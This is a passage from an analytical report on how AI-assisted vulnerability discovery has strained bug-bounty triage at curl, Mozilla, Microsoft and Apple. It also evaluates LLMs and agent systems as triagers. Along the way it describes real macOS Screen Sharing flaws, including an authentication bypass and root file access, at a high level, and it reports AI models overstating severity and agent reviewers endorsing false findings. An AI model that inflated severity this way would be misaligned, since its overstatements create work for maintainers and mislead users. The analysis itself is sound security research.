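These differences make it hard to compare what Mythos Preview found in the two projects. Mozilla used it to find 271 security bugs, which it fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In curl, the model found one low-severity flaw, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others in the industry attribute the result to curl's strong security. That explanation has some merit, because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in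 curl over the previous eight to ten months. Mozilla also ran the search itself, with a system that wrote and ran tests and discarded suspected bugs it could not reproduce. Mozilla doesn't report how many findings were discarded, so the share that was confirmed is unknown.

A short list of findings also doesn't show that little was left to find. The May report on curl listed no memory errors and included HTTP/2 among the areas covered. If the September flaw was already in the code, the scan missed it.

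### How far judges agree on severity

Severity ratings depend on the same assumptions about who could attack and how. In the CVSS formula, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read data, change it and shut down the service without logging in scores 9.8 (critical). If the attacker must already have administrator rights, the score drops to 7.2 (high). If that attacker can only read data, it drops to 4.9 (medium).

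A real flaw in MinIO, a data-storage program, was downgraded in the same steps. Mythos Preview rated it critical, an outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO's maintainers settled on medium. The attack requires a master credential for the system and only lets the attacker read data. Mythos Preview also rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates tasks across many machines, as critical. Its maintainers scored the flaw 2.3, or low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such conditions are hard to work out from source code alone.

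Several groups have compared Claude's ratings with other people's on a larger scale. Anthropic had expert contractors review 198 reports, and WaveSpeedAI, an AI company, gives the results on its blog. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a review of 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Outside firms did nearly all of that work. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's ratings with those of the maintainers who received the reports. Help Net Security reports on a similar comparison by Echo, a software supply chain company, for 27 flaws with CVE numbers.

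| Who gave the second rating | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's expert contractors | 198 | 89% at the same level, 98% within one level |
| Mostly outside security firms | 1,752 rated high or critical by Claude | 90.6% valid, 62.4% still high or critical |
| Maintainers, in Garrity's comparison | All those with both ratings | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |
| Maintainers and independent scorers, in Echo's comparison | 27 | 13 the same, 13 lower, 1 higher |
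| The curl team, November 2026 | 45 | 4 the same, 41 lower |

The 89% in the first row and the many downgrades in the second could both be right if most flaws aren't severe, just as an accurate triager can accept many false reports when few valid ones arrive. If 200 of 1,000 flaws are severe, a rater who is right about 90% of the severe flaws and 90% of the rest marks 260 as severe, 180 of them correctly. Someone who re-examines only those 260 will uphold 69% of the ratings. The firms' results are similar. Mythos Preview rated 27% of its findings high or critical, and of those the firms found valid, 69% kept a high or critical rating.

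The maintainers' ratings are harder to explain this way. If Claude rated 91.5% of the findings as severe and the maintainers only 51.3%, the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of its severe ratings. Real agreement may be even lower. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that maintainers' ratings typically come from published advisories, so the comparison probably leaves out most findings that maintainers refused to treat as vulnerabilities. Maintainers know more than outside firms about how people run their software, but they also have more reason to want a low rating.

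Human raters are inconsistent too. In Wunder and colleagues' repeat test, 68% of participants changed their ratings. That figure counts people, not ratings, so it can't be compared directly with Claude's 89%. But inconsistency alone should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, and in Echo's comparison the model overstated severity in 13 of the 14 disagreements. The selection of flaws may also explain some of this imbalance, since Claude had rated 23 of the 27 high or critical, and critical is the highest rating.

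The curl batch also shows a weakness in counting ratings "within one level" of each other. If "none" counts as the level below low, all 45 of the scanner's ratings were within one level of the team's, even for the report that had the problem backwards. Yet the team accepted only five. The difference between low and none matters most at curl, because only flaws rated low or higher get a CVE number.

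The curl project gives each of its own vulnerabilities one of four severity levels, often by comparing it with recent cases, and doesn't publish CVSS scores. Stenberg objects to how people use the scores. Security products raise an alarm whenever a program has a CVE above a certain score, and some users delete parts of their operating system to silence the alarm. Some companies have contracts that require them to respond within a fixed number of days. An overstated rating can therefore cause work for people who never see the report.

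### An overeager critic or a stricter judge?

Anthropic and curl count different things, which explains part of the gap between their figures. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) says outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% as "true positives". This category includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. If the curl reports are counted in roughly the same way, 41 of the 45 (91%) are true positives because they described real problems.

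The 94.2% also applies only to the findings that somebody reviewed, out of nearly 38,000 candidates. Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that look most serious. Commenting on an earlier version of the figure, Echo warned that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample.

Garrity is also sceptical of Anthropic's rate because, in late summer, the company's public ledger of findings contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because under its definitions Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits the details, and the edited version gets a new entry. Overloaded maintainers are also slow to fix bugs, so a small number of fixes doesn't show that the findings were wrong.

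Still, the models do classify too many things as vulnerabilities. Three of the five "confirmed" findings in May described documented behaviour, and four of the 45 reports in November described no real problem. None of these seven would count as a vulnerability even under a more lenient threshold. Stenberg said the November reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

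The curl team had also been raising its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, which by a rough calculation might explain around six of the 40 rejections. If about a quarter of the 41 real problems had counted as vulnerabilities, as among curl's reports earlier in the year, the team would have accepted about 11 instead of five. The higher standard could explain more rejections if the scanner's findings were unusually serious, but the scanner had rated nearly all of them low.

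Both sides had something to gain from how they counted vulnerabilities. Anthropic sells the models, and high counts make them look capable. Curl's maintainers were exhausted, and each bug they declined to call a vulnerability meant one less advisory to write. VulnCheck, where Garrity published his analysis, and Echo also sell security products, so they are not neutral either.

An outsider could check how much stricter curl's standard became, because the 45 reports are public, and so are the advisories for the low-severity vulnerabilities curl accepted in the spring. They could remove the verdicts, mix the 36 ordinary bugs with those earlier vulnerabilities, and ask experienced reviewers to rank them all by danger to users. If many of the rejected bugs ranked above the accepted vulnerabilities, the stricter standard would explain more of the low acceptance rate than the calculation suggests.

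Scanners might also do better if they were given each project's definition of an attack. Anthropic says the model in Claude Security, a separate product that companies use on their own code, bases severity on the project's threat model, which describes who might attack the software and what they could already do. That might have helped with the MinIO and Temporal flaws, where the attacker needed privileged credentials. Sending test cases and leaving the classification to the maintainers, as was done with Firefox, avoids the problem but requires people with time to classify everything. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's spring fixes. At curl, 11 bugs from the November batch were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them, and he was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

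## Microsoft and Apple: time lost on false reports and real flaws turned away

Microsoft and Apple have far more money and staff than the curl project, but both have had trouble sorting the flaw reports they receive.

### What it costs to show that a flaw does not exist

In October 2026 Joe Miller gave a talk at Offensive AI Con, a security conference, about running Microsoft's queue of bug reports. Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, was in the audience and relays the main figures in *Needle problem?* (2026). Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported issue did not exist. The share of reports with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%.

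Microsoft's own posts are vaguer. *Strengthening secure software at global scale* mentions only "thousands" of reports a year, including some from the company's own engineers. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reports that the Microsoft Security Response Center was receiving hundreds or even thousands a month before the AI surge. A tenfold rise to 10,000 a month implies a starting point of about 1,000, which fits both descriptions.

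If 24% of 10,000 monthly reports need no fix and each takes an hour to check, Microsoft spends 2,400 hours a month on them, the working time of about 15 engineers. With a tenth as many reports and the share needing no fix at its peak of 42%, checking them would take 420 hours. This second figure is only an illustration, because the share may have peaked after the number of reports had already risen.

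| Reports a month | Nothing to fix | Hours a month, at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42% | 420 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 24% | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 42% | 4,200 |

Ellis says that the ratio improved while the load exploded. He must be right that the load is higher than before the surge, since even 1,000 reports that were all false would have taken only 1,000 hours. But if the share of false reports peaked when Microsoft was already receiving more than about 5,700 reports a month, the company now spends less time on them than it did at the peak.

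The 2,400-hour figure could be too low, because an hour is the minimum, or too high, because some false reports are obvious. Ellis says that obvious junk is quick to close, while reports that look as though they might be real take a long time.

Not all of the other 76% are vulnerabilities. They may include duplicates, ordinary bugs and flaws that Microsoft considers too minor to fix soon. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* counts 2,531 reports that earned a bounty in the year to June 2026, about a quarter of the number Microsoft now receives in a month. This comparison doesn't give the share of reports that are confirmed either, because most of that year probably came before the monthly volume reached 10,000.

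### Should a queue ever risk rejecting a real flaw?

Ellis writes that Bugcrowd and many others designed their queues so that triagers would almost never reject a real vulnerability. He says that wrongly accepting a report wastes an hour, while wrongly rejecting one leaves the flaw in place and teaches the reporter that the queue isn't worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw may not report it. He still thinks the principle is right, but says that companies built too much around it. They give every plausible report a skilled person's time, which worked only while plausible false reports were rare.

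For a single report, the principle holds even when most reports are worthless. Suppose that an hour of an engineer's time costs $100 and that rejecting a real flaw does $50,000 of damage on average. An hour spent checking a report is then worthwhile if the report has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being right. But when the team doesn't have enough hours to check every report, time spent on one is taken from another.

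Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a month and needs one hour to investigate each report. At first it receives 200 real reports and 800 false ones a month, so it can investigate them all. Then the number of false reports rises to 3,800. The team can keep investigating reports in the order they arrive, or it can first read each one for three minutes and throw out the least convincing. Suppose this quick reading removes 90% of the false reports and 5% of the real ones.

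| Reports in the month | What the team does | Real flaws found | Real flaws rejected | Real flaws left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 real, 800 false | Investigates everything | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 real, 3,800 false | Investigates in order of arrival | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| 200 real, 3,800 false | Reads quickly, then investigates the rest | 190 | 10 | 0 |

In the busy month, a team that refuses to risk a wrong rejection finds 50 real flaws and has no mistakes in its records, while a team that accepts the risk finds 190. In the quiet month, though, the quick reading would have thrown out 10 real flaws for no benefit, so it makes sense only when the team can't keep up.

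The result also depends on how well people can judge a report in three minutes, and AI has made that harder. If the quick reading removed only half of the false reports, the team would have 2,090 reports left and 800 hours to investigate them. It would find about 73 of the real flaws, which is still more than 50 but doesn't solve the problem.

Microsoft could also pay for more hours. At $100 an hour, 2,400 hours a month would cost $2.9 million a year, compared with the $20 million it paid in bounties. Ellis says more people wouldn't fix triage, because the judgements are hard and stressful. He has a point about the difficulty, but ProPublica describes the response centre as perennially understaffed, and former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft treats security fixes as a cost and prefers to put its best engineers on new products. Microsoft said it doesn't discuss staffing decisions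 but had invested in people and AI-powered triage.

### Apple's cap on open reports

Ellis is also sceptical of limits on who can submit reports and how many. He accepts them as a way to gain time, but argues that a vulnerability someone has found is a risk whether or not the vendor has time to read the report. Apple's experience in the summer of 2026 supports his argument, although less strongly than the headlines suggested.

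In June Apple limited how many new reports a researcher could have open at once. Anyone who reached the limit had to wait 30 days or ask for a higher one. MacDailyNews' *Apple limits bug bounty programs as it struggles to keep pace* (2026), which relays a Financial Times investigation, reports that Apple uses AI to help with triage but a person still has to confirm each alleged flaw. Apple still credited AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI with finding real vulnerabilities that it had just fixed, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Caps Bug Reports After Surge in Fake AI Security Flaws* (2026).

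Bynario, a security company in Milan with seven employees, reached the cap after using ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS, the Mac's operating system, in three weeks. Apple's portal rejected its report of one that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, because Bynario already had too many reports open.

*Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) identifies the blocked flaw as CVE-2026-43760, in Screen Sharing, which lets someone see and control a Mac from another computer. An older way of connecting uses a separate password that isn't tied to any user account. Bynario found that when someone connected this way, the programs that copy files could keep the powers of root, the account with full control of the Mac. Someone who had the password could therefore read protected files or create a file that let them run commands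 as root.

TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* blames the flood of AI slop. Apple's portal blocked Bynario's report, so no triager read it and wrongly rejected it. Apple later contacted the company and fixed CVE-2026-43760 on 27 July. The cap began in June, so it could have delayed that fix by eight weeks at most. The Financial Times reported in early August that Apple was still reviewing Bynario's submissions, so other flaws may have waited longer.

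A cap on open reports can be hardest on people who find real flaws. If Apple counts a report as open until it ships a fix, a real report may count toward the cap for months, while a false one stops counting as soon as someone closes it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量* (2026), says that Bynario reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025, one of which Apple fixed that November, and five more in 2026 before the portal refused any others. TechSpot says instead that the cap blocked those five. Making researchers choose what to send first could be useful, but they may have already reached the cap when they find the worst flaw.

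### When a serious flaw looks like a minor one

Apple and Bynario also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Apple wrote in its advisory that an app might be able to access "user-sensitive data". Fitzl reports in *Inside the screensharingd bugs* that Bynario thought this description substantially understated a flaw that let an attacker run commands as root. TechRadar gives the flaw's severity score as 8.6 out of 10, which is high.

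The same program contained a worse flaw that Apple may have fixed without recognising it. The researcher Pedro Vilaça had found a way to connect without a password but had not told Apple. When an attacker sent an oversized message during login, the program stopped checking and mistakenly returned the code for success. Apple's update of 27 July removed the flaw, but none of its notes on Screen Sharing mentioned a way around the password. Vilaça believes the fix was a side effect of Apple's work on another report, which Apple had described as being about a remote attacker's ability to make the service unavailable.

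If Vilaça is right, somebody reported a symptom of the flaw and Apple accepted the report, but Apple's advisory described far less harm than an attacker could do. Apple has never said whether it knew about the greater harm. The fix still protected users, but they would have remained exposed if Apple had treated the report as minor and postponed it.

They had little time once a flaw of this kind became known. On 6 August Apple issued an emergency update for a second way around the password, which Bynario had reported. *No Country for Old Passwords*, by the security firm Calif, describes how the firm's researchers compared the old and new versions of the software and built working attacks for both login flaws in about four hours. By 12 August the Dutch national cybersecurity centre was reporting real attacks on Macs that lacked the emergency update. In every case it knew of, the attacker had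 gained root access and installed software to mine cryptocurrency.

Microsoft postpones fixing flaws that it considers less serious. ProPublica saw a recording and slides from an internal meeting in May 2026 about SharePoint, its software for sharing documents. In April alone, Claude Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint. The team planned to fix the critical ones first, move on to the important ones in August, and then start on roughly 300 moderate ones. The documents did not mention low-severity flaws.

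Microsoft had found these flaws itself, so it was not turning away anyone's report. But the same policy probably affects outsiders. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* says that flaws found with AI go through the same validation and prioritisation as every other report.

The objection to postponing minor flaws is that an attacker can combine several of them into a serious attack, which is called chaining. For example, one of the Screen Sharing flaws gives root access to files, and another gets past the login. With only the first, an attacker would still need a password, and with only the second, they might reach just an ordinary user's files. Together, the flaws give a stranger control of the machine. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, told ProPublica that four low-level flaws can add up to a high-severity one, and that Microsoft's approach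 may underestimate the risk. Nguyen now advises Anthropic, which sells the kind of AI model that makes chaining easier.

Triagers can't check every combination of flaws by hand. A list of 300 moderate flaws contains 44,850 pairs and about 331 million sets of four. Most of those sets would be useless to an attacker, since the flaws have to work together, but triagers can't tell which sets are dangerous by grading the flaws one at a time.

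Microsoft replied that it had long considered chaining when assessing vulnerabilities, and that its decisions also depend on how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and how it would affect customers. It added that it always reconsiders whether to raise its ratings of flaws it previously rated low or moderate. In the Patch Tuesday note, however, it says that "at this time" it is not changing its criteria for deciding when a flaw needs a fix.

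On 14 July Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws, only seven of which were rated low or moderate. Hackers were already exploiting one of the seven, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaw reports. A low or moderate rating therefore doesn't guarantee that attackers will ignore a flaw. These figures can't show how often attackers exploit such flaws, because Microsoft may have fixed this one early in response to the attacks.

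### Facebook's rejection of Khalil Shreateh

Facebook made a much plainer mistake in August 2013. Khalil Shreateh, a Palestinian researcher, had found that he could post on any Facebook user's timeline, even if they were not friends. To demonstrate this, he posted on the timeline of a woman who had been at college with Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and sent the security team a link. The engineer who opened it saw only an error, because the woman's posts were visible only to her friends. When Shreateh tried again, Facebook replied that this was not a bug.

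Shreateh then posted on Zuckerberg's timeline. A Facebook engineer contacted him within minutes, and the company fixed the flaw. Facebook refused to pay him because he had tested the flaw on real people's accounts without their permission. Its security chief, Joe Sullivan, admitted that the team had been too hasty and dismissive.

Shreateh's report was poor because it contained a link but no clear steps. Facebook was receiving about 40 reports a day and rewarding fewer than 5% of them, so an engineer who saw an error page had good reason to expect a false report. But the engineer would have seen the same error if the report were true. Facebook could have settled the matter by trying to post from one test account to another that was not its friend.

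Other vendors have left real flaws unresolved without calling them false. Denis Tokarev reported four flaws in iOS, the iPhone's operating system, to Apple between March and May 2021. Apple fixed one without crediting him, and the other three were still unfixed when he published them that September. Apple then apologised. The flaws were real but not the most urgent kind, because an attacker would first have had to get a malicious app into the App Store. Programmes have also rejected reports of leaked keys under their rules on proof.

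### How a company could find its wrong rejections

The public knows about these cases because the reporters publicized them. Shreateh posted on Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook timeline, and Tokarev published his findings. When a reporter gives up quietly, the only evidence left is a closed report, which the company counts as a correct rejection. Known cases can therefore prove that wrong rejections happen but not how often, and nobody knows the overall rate.

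Microsoft's "nothing to fix" figure can't provide it either, because the figure depends on how careful the reporters are as well as how skilled the engineers are. Its fall to 24% is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the 2,400 reports a month still closed as "nothing to fix" describe real flaws.

A company could estimate that number by drawing some of those reports at random and having other engineers reinvestigate them. The second group should not see the original verdict. They should not see the reporter's name either, because reporters with higher reputations tend to get better verdicts. Suppose Microsoft drew 300 of the 2,400 and the second group found three real flaws. The best estimate would be that 1% of the rejections were wrong, or 24 a month, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 70. If a random sample of *n* reports contained no real flaws, the true share could still be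 as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which for 300 reports is also 1%, or 24 a month.

If repeating each investigation took four hours, the audit would need 1,200 hours. That is half the time Microsoft now spends on such reports in a month, but it would not have to repeat the audit every month. It could also review a larger share of the reports where mistakes are more likely. If engineers had closed 400 reports because they could not reproduce the flaw and 2,000 because the claim was plainly wrong, auditors could review 200 from the first group and 100 from the second. Each real flaw they found in the first group would then count as two in the estimate, and each one in the second would count as 20.

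The share of rejections that are wrong differs from the share of real flaws that triagers reject. If Microsoft rejects 24 real flaws a month and accepts 1,176, it rejects 2% of the real flaws reported to it. If it accepts only 96, it rejects 20%.

Planting real flaws in the queue would measure that second share directly. A company would take flaws that it had confirmed but not yet fixed, write them up as if strangers had found them, and count how many the triagers rejected. If they rejected five of 100, the company could infer that they miss about 5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 11%. Microsoft had more than enough flaws for this test in mid-May, when it had not yet fixed most of the hundreds of critical and important ones that Mythos Preview had found in its popular products. The planted reports would have to vary in quality as much as real ones do. If they all came with clear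 steps and a working reproducer, the test would not catch mistakes like the one Facebook made with Shreateh.

Using later reports to estimate how many real flaws a company has rejected takes less work but is less accurate. Suppose other people independently report 20% of a company's accepted flaws again within a year. If ten of its rejected reports match flaws it accepts from later reports in that time, the company might estimate that it rejected about 50 real flaws. This assumes that people rediscover rejected flaws as often as accepted ones. They probably rediscover rejected flaws less often, because obscure flaws are harder both to find and to confirm, so the true number could be higher.

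All these methods still need someone to decide what counts as a real flaw. Microsoft asks reporters to check that an issue meets its definition of a vulnerability before they submit it. If Microsoft's staff did the audit with the same definition, they would find cases where an engineer failed to reproduce a flaw, but not cases where the definition was too narrow.

### What the judge stands to gain

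A vendor that runs its own programme has a conflict of interest that would disqualify a judge in court. It defines what counts as a vulnerability, decides whether a report meets the definition, and pays if it does. It also rates the severity and usually writes the public description.

Microsoft probably has little reason to reject a report just to save the bounty. Its awards averaged about $7,900 per eligible report, which matters far more to the reporter than to a company of Microsoft's size. Avoiding the work of fixing and testing is a stronger reason, especially if managers see that work as a distraction from new products. A company also has a reason to describe an embarrassing flaw mildly in its advisory, although Apple may have described the flaw Bynario reported that way out of caution or habit.

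Vendors have reasons to accept reports too. Customers suffer if attackers exploit a flaw that the vendor rejected, and a frustrated reporter can publish or sell it. TechSpot puts the black-market value of Bynario's exploit at up to $200,000. This pressure works best for reporters who know they are right and can prove it. An inexperienced reporter may believe a confident rejection.

Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd mediate between researchers and vendors, but the vendors are their customers. Ellis says that a platform has commercial reasons to worry about how every statistic looks, whereas Microsoft can admit how much of its queue is worthless. He also takes some of the blame for the industry's problems. Companies like his sold security to buyers who did not really care about it, he writes, so they competed on volume and relied on it to make up for thin margins.

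The person who reads the reports can misuse them for personal gain. In July 2022 HackerOne disclosed that one of its employees had copied reports from the platform and sent them to customers under another name to collect bounties. The employee triaged reports for many customers and had access to the details from 4 April to 23 June. They contacted seven customers and received a handful of payments. HackerOne began investigating on 22 June, after a customer complained about a threatening message from someone who had reported a flaw outside the platform. HackerOne found from its access logs that only one employee had opened all the reports that customers suspected had been copied.

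Triagers need to see a reproducer to test a flaw, and anyone who has the reproducer can claim to have found the flaw. The copies in this case were easy to notice because the customers already had the original reports. A more careful thief could first reject the original as invalid, so that the copy looked like a new discovery. Access logs would show that the triager had opened the report, as triagers are supposed to do, and someone would have to investigate the rejected report again to learn that the flaw was real.

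## AI models as triagers: a test on 9,942 HackerOne reports

When a team has too many reports to investigate, a quick first reading can help by weeding out the weakest ones, provided it is accurate. Bounty programmes have begun to use AI models for this because they read quickly and cheaply. In November 2025, Zheng and colleagues published a test of how well the models tell valid reports from invalid ones.

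The researchers collected 9,942 public reports from 316 programmes on HackerOne. The programmes had accepted 8,542 of these and rejected 1,400. The researchers set aside 1,989 reports for testing, with the same proportion of accepted reports, and had GPT-5 and DeepSeek judge each one. They prompted each model to act as an expert bounty reviewer and answer only with a 1 if the report was valid, or a 0 if it was informative, not applicable or spam. The models received the text of the report but no information about what the programme paid for, and they couldn't run any code.

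The researchers also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on the other 7,953 reports and their verdicts.

| Judge | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.2% | 27.5% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek | 84.6% | 43.9% | 78.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on past verdicts | 95.6% | 42.5% | 88.1% |
| Accepting everything unread | 100% | 0% | 85.9% |

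### Why 82% accuracy is a poor result

GPT-5 and DeepSeek were right less often than someone who accepted every report without reading it. About six in seven test reports were valid, so a model that accepts nearly all of them will have high overall accuracy, which hides this problem. When valid and invalid reports count equally, GPT-5 scores 59%, DeepSeek 64% and RoBERTa 69%, compared with 50% for accepting everything, so the models picked up only a little from the text.

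Most real queues contain far more invalid reports. In 2025 only about 5% of curl's reports were genuine vulnerabilities. The formula for precision gives the following results for 1,000 reports, 50 of them valid, if the models make errors at the same rates as in the test:

| Judge | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Acceptances that are correct | Valid rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 689 | 6% | 4 |
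| DeepSeek | 42 | 533 | 7% | 8 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 546 | 8% | 2 |
| Accepting everything unread | 50 | 950 | 5% | 0 |

An acceptance from GPT-5 would therefore mean almost nothing. The rejections are more useful. RoBERTa would remove about 400 invalid reports along with two that describe real flaws, and an overloaded team might accept that loss if people still investigated the remaining 594 reports.

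Some of the errors came from missing information rather than poor judgement. Zheng and colleagues found that the models often failed on plausible reports that were out of scope, and on reports with little text. One report consisted of a short description and a screenshot showing that a website revealed where it stored its files. The problem was real, but the reviewer closed the report as informative because the programme did not cover that site, which nobody could have worked out from the text alone.

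The test also treats the programmes' verdicts as correct. If a programme wrongly rejected a real flaw and GPT-5 accepted it, the test counts that as GPT-5's mistake. Public reports are also not typical of all reports. HackerOne closed 28% of all reports as not applicable or spam in early 2016, twice the share of invalid reports in this dataset, even though the dataset was also meant to include reports closed as informative. The models may do better or worse on unpublished invalid reports. They may also have seen some of the public reports and their verdicts during training, which would inflate their scores.

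### Showing the model how people judged similar reports

Zheng and colleagues then gave GPT-5 some of the knowledge a reviewer would have. They tried this only on reports of information disclosure (flaws that reveal something private), the most common category in the data.

First they added the programme's list of web addresses and other assets that were in or out of scope. Then they tried a taxonomy of reasons for rejecting such reports. For example, the exposed version number might be public anyway, the leaked password might be a placeholder for testing, or the software might be working as intended. For each new report, they used a program to find up to three very similar earlier reports and add them to the prompt. If an earlier report was invalid, the prompt also included the reason it was rejected.

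| What GPT-5 received | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 87.2% | 29.3% | 78.1% |
| Report and scope | 76.8% | 33.3% | 69.9% |
| Report, taxonomy and similar reports | 89.1% | 85.6% | 88.5% |
| All of these | 79.1% | 86.3% | 80.3% |

The taxonomy and examples would raise the share of accepted reports that are valid from 6% to 25% in a queue where 5% of all reports are valid. The scope list helped GPT-5 reject slightly more invalid reports but also made it reject many more valid ones. The researchers suggest that lists of addresses are too general to help a model judge a report's content.

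The improvement may be smaller for unfamiliar flaws. The program retrieved only very similar earlier reports. In the pairs the researchers checked by hand, both reports described essentially the same issue. In one case, GPT-5 had wrongly rejected a report about a video that exposed a hacker's email address. It changed its answer after the program found an earlier report of the same kind, which the new report itself cited. Experienced triagers use precedents too, and precedents are a sensible way to handle repeated claims. But they help little with a new kind of flaw, and if staff wrongly rejected the first report of a flaw, the model may reject the next one for the same reason.

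### Do triagers favour reporters with a good record?

The researchers also looked for signs that people judge the reporter as well as the report. They found 259 pairs of reports that described nearly the same flaw but received different verdicts. In 155 pairs (60%) the reporter with the higher reputation got the better verdict, and in 66 (25%) the reporter with the lower reputation did. Excluding the other 38 pairs, which were ties, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better verdict 70% of the time.

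One pair of reports concerned clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a real web page inside another so that visitors click on things they can't see. A reporter with a reputation of 8,342 reported a case to Palo Alto Software, which fixed the problem. A reporter with a reputation of 44 sent almost the same demonstration to Kubernetes, which closed it as informative because a hidden click could not change anything sensitive. Zheng and colleagues present this as inconsistent judgement, but both programmes may have been right, because the verdicts concern different websites. Clickjacking matters if a click can delete an account, but hardly matters on a page that people only read.

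Verdicts also affect reputation, because each one adds or subtracts points. If two newcomers send the same report and only one has it accepted, that person will have the higher reputation afterwards. The researchers took the scores from public profiles, so at least some of the pattern could appear even if triagers never looked at a name.

A second analysis used RoBERTa's verdicts for comparison. When RoBERTa rejected a report, the programme had nevertheless accepted it in 59% of cases if the reporter was in the upper half by reputation, and in 31% if they were in the lower half. The researchers infer that reviewers are more lenient towards reporters they trust. But their figures also imply that programmes accepted about 93% of all reports from the upper half and 79% from the lower half. Suppose those shares reflect the true quality of the reports, and RoBERTa makes errors at its usual rates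 for both groups:

| Per 1,000 reports | Valid but rejected by RoBERTa | Invalid and rejected by RoBERTa | Share of its rejections that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half by reputation | 41 | 31 | 57% |
| Lower half by reputation | 35 | 89 | 28% |

Nearly the whole gap appears even without favouritism. This doesn't prove that the reviewers were fair, because favouritism could have contributed to the difference between 93% and 79% itself. A second review with the names removed would be a much better test.

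It can still be reasonable to consider a reporter's record. Suppose a report is written in a way that is three times as common among invalid reports as among valid ones. If 93% of reports from the reporter's group are valid, this report still has about an 81% chance of being valid. If 79% are valid, the chance is about 56%. A triager who can't check the claim would lose useful evidence by ignoring the record.

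If there is a reproducer to run, though, the reporter's record should affect only which report the triager tests first. A newcomer whose report is rejected in a close call because of a weak record ends up with a weaker one, which puts their next report at a greater disadvantage. An AI judge trained on past verdicts and given reporters' records could repeat this thousands of times.

### What changes when the AI can run code

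Stronger models have come out since this test, and some triage systems now also try to reproduce the reported flaw. The most detailed account of such a system is Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, from August 2026. Elastic, which makes search software, received more than 1,390 bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined.

Elastic's system first has Anthropic's Claude analyse the report in eight stages. For example, Claude has to identify a realistic attacker and ask whether that person already has the access the flaw would give them. A second AI reviewer forms its own view before seeing the first analysis. If the report seems worth testing, the system installs Elastic's software on a temporary machine, follows the reporter's steps and interprets the result. Processing a typical report costs about $2, and an engineer makes the final decision.

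Elastic found that the system agreed with its staff on 85% of 764 past reports. The company had tuned the rules on its whole archive of more than 3,300 reports, which presumably included those 764, so new reports may be harder. Elastic says performance on new reports is what matters, but it had not yet published figures for that. The comparison also seems to cover the system's written analysis, not its reproduction of the reported flaws.

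In a smaller sample of 300 reports, five rounds of tuning raised accuracy from 75% to 84% and the share of acceptances that were correct from 52% to 68%. Elastic doesn't report how many valid reports the system missed, and the number can't be worked out from these figures. The final figures would fit a sample in which 34% of reports were valid and the system accepted all the valid ones, or one in which 22% were valid and it accepted only half of those.

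Elastic confirmed about half of the reports it tried to reproduce. The rest either failed to reproduce, often because the reporter had used an old version, or showed normal behaviour for the reporter's settings. All of these reports had looked worth testing after a careful reading, so running the code added information. Some of the reports that failed to reproduce may still have described real flaws, since the system can't yet automate complicated attacks that need a browser.

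*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes using groups of AI agents to find flaws and then argue against their own findings. Ten reviewers unanimously endorsed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have let attackers decrypt messages by watching how the software reacted to altered ones. Another agent compiled OpenSSL and tested the claim, and that single test showed the flaw did not exist. The reviewers also made the opposite mistake, unanimously rejecting a finding in lcms2, a library for handling colours. A person later revived the finding, and it received a CVE number.

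Ten opinions from similar models are worth much less than ten independent ones. Agarwal cites research in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Cloudflare recommends validating findings with a different model from the one that discovered them. In Agarwal's project, reviewers from a different model family caught about five false findings, or 3% of all those rejected. That is a modest gain, but the earlier stages had missed all of them.

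Running code to check a report has limits too. *Ulysses* (2026), which presents a system for building working attacks on websites, estimates that about half of the published advisories it sampled had no proof that the flaw was exploitable, so a triage system would have to create the missing test itself. Ethereum Foundation's *triage is the product* (2026) describes reproducers that work only by calling a function in a way the real program never does. The foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has also seen mathematical proofs that a computer accepts because the statement they prove is trivially true. In both cases the check passes, so someone still has to notice that it tested the wrong thing.

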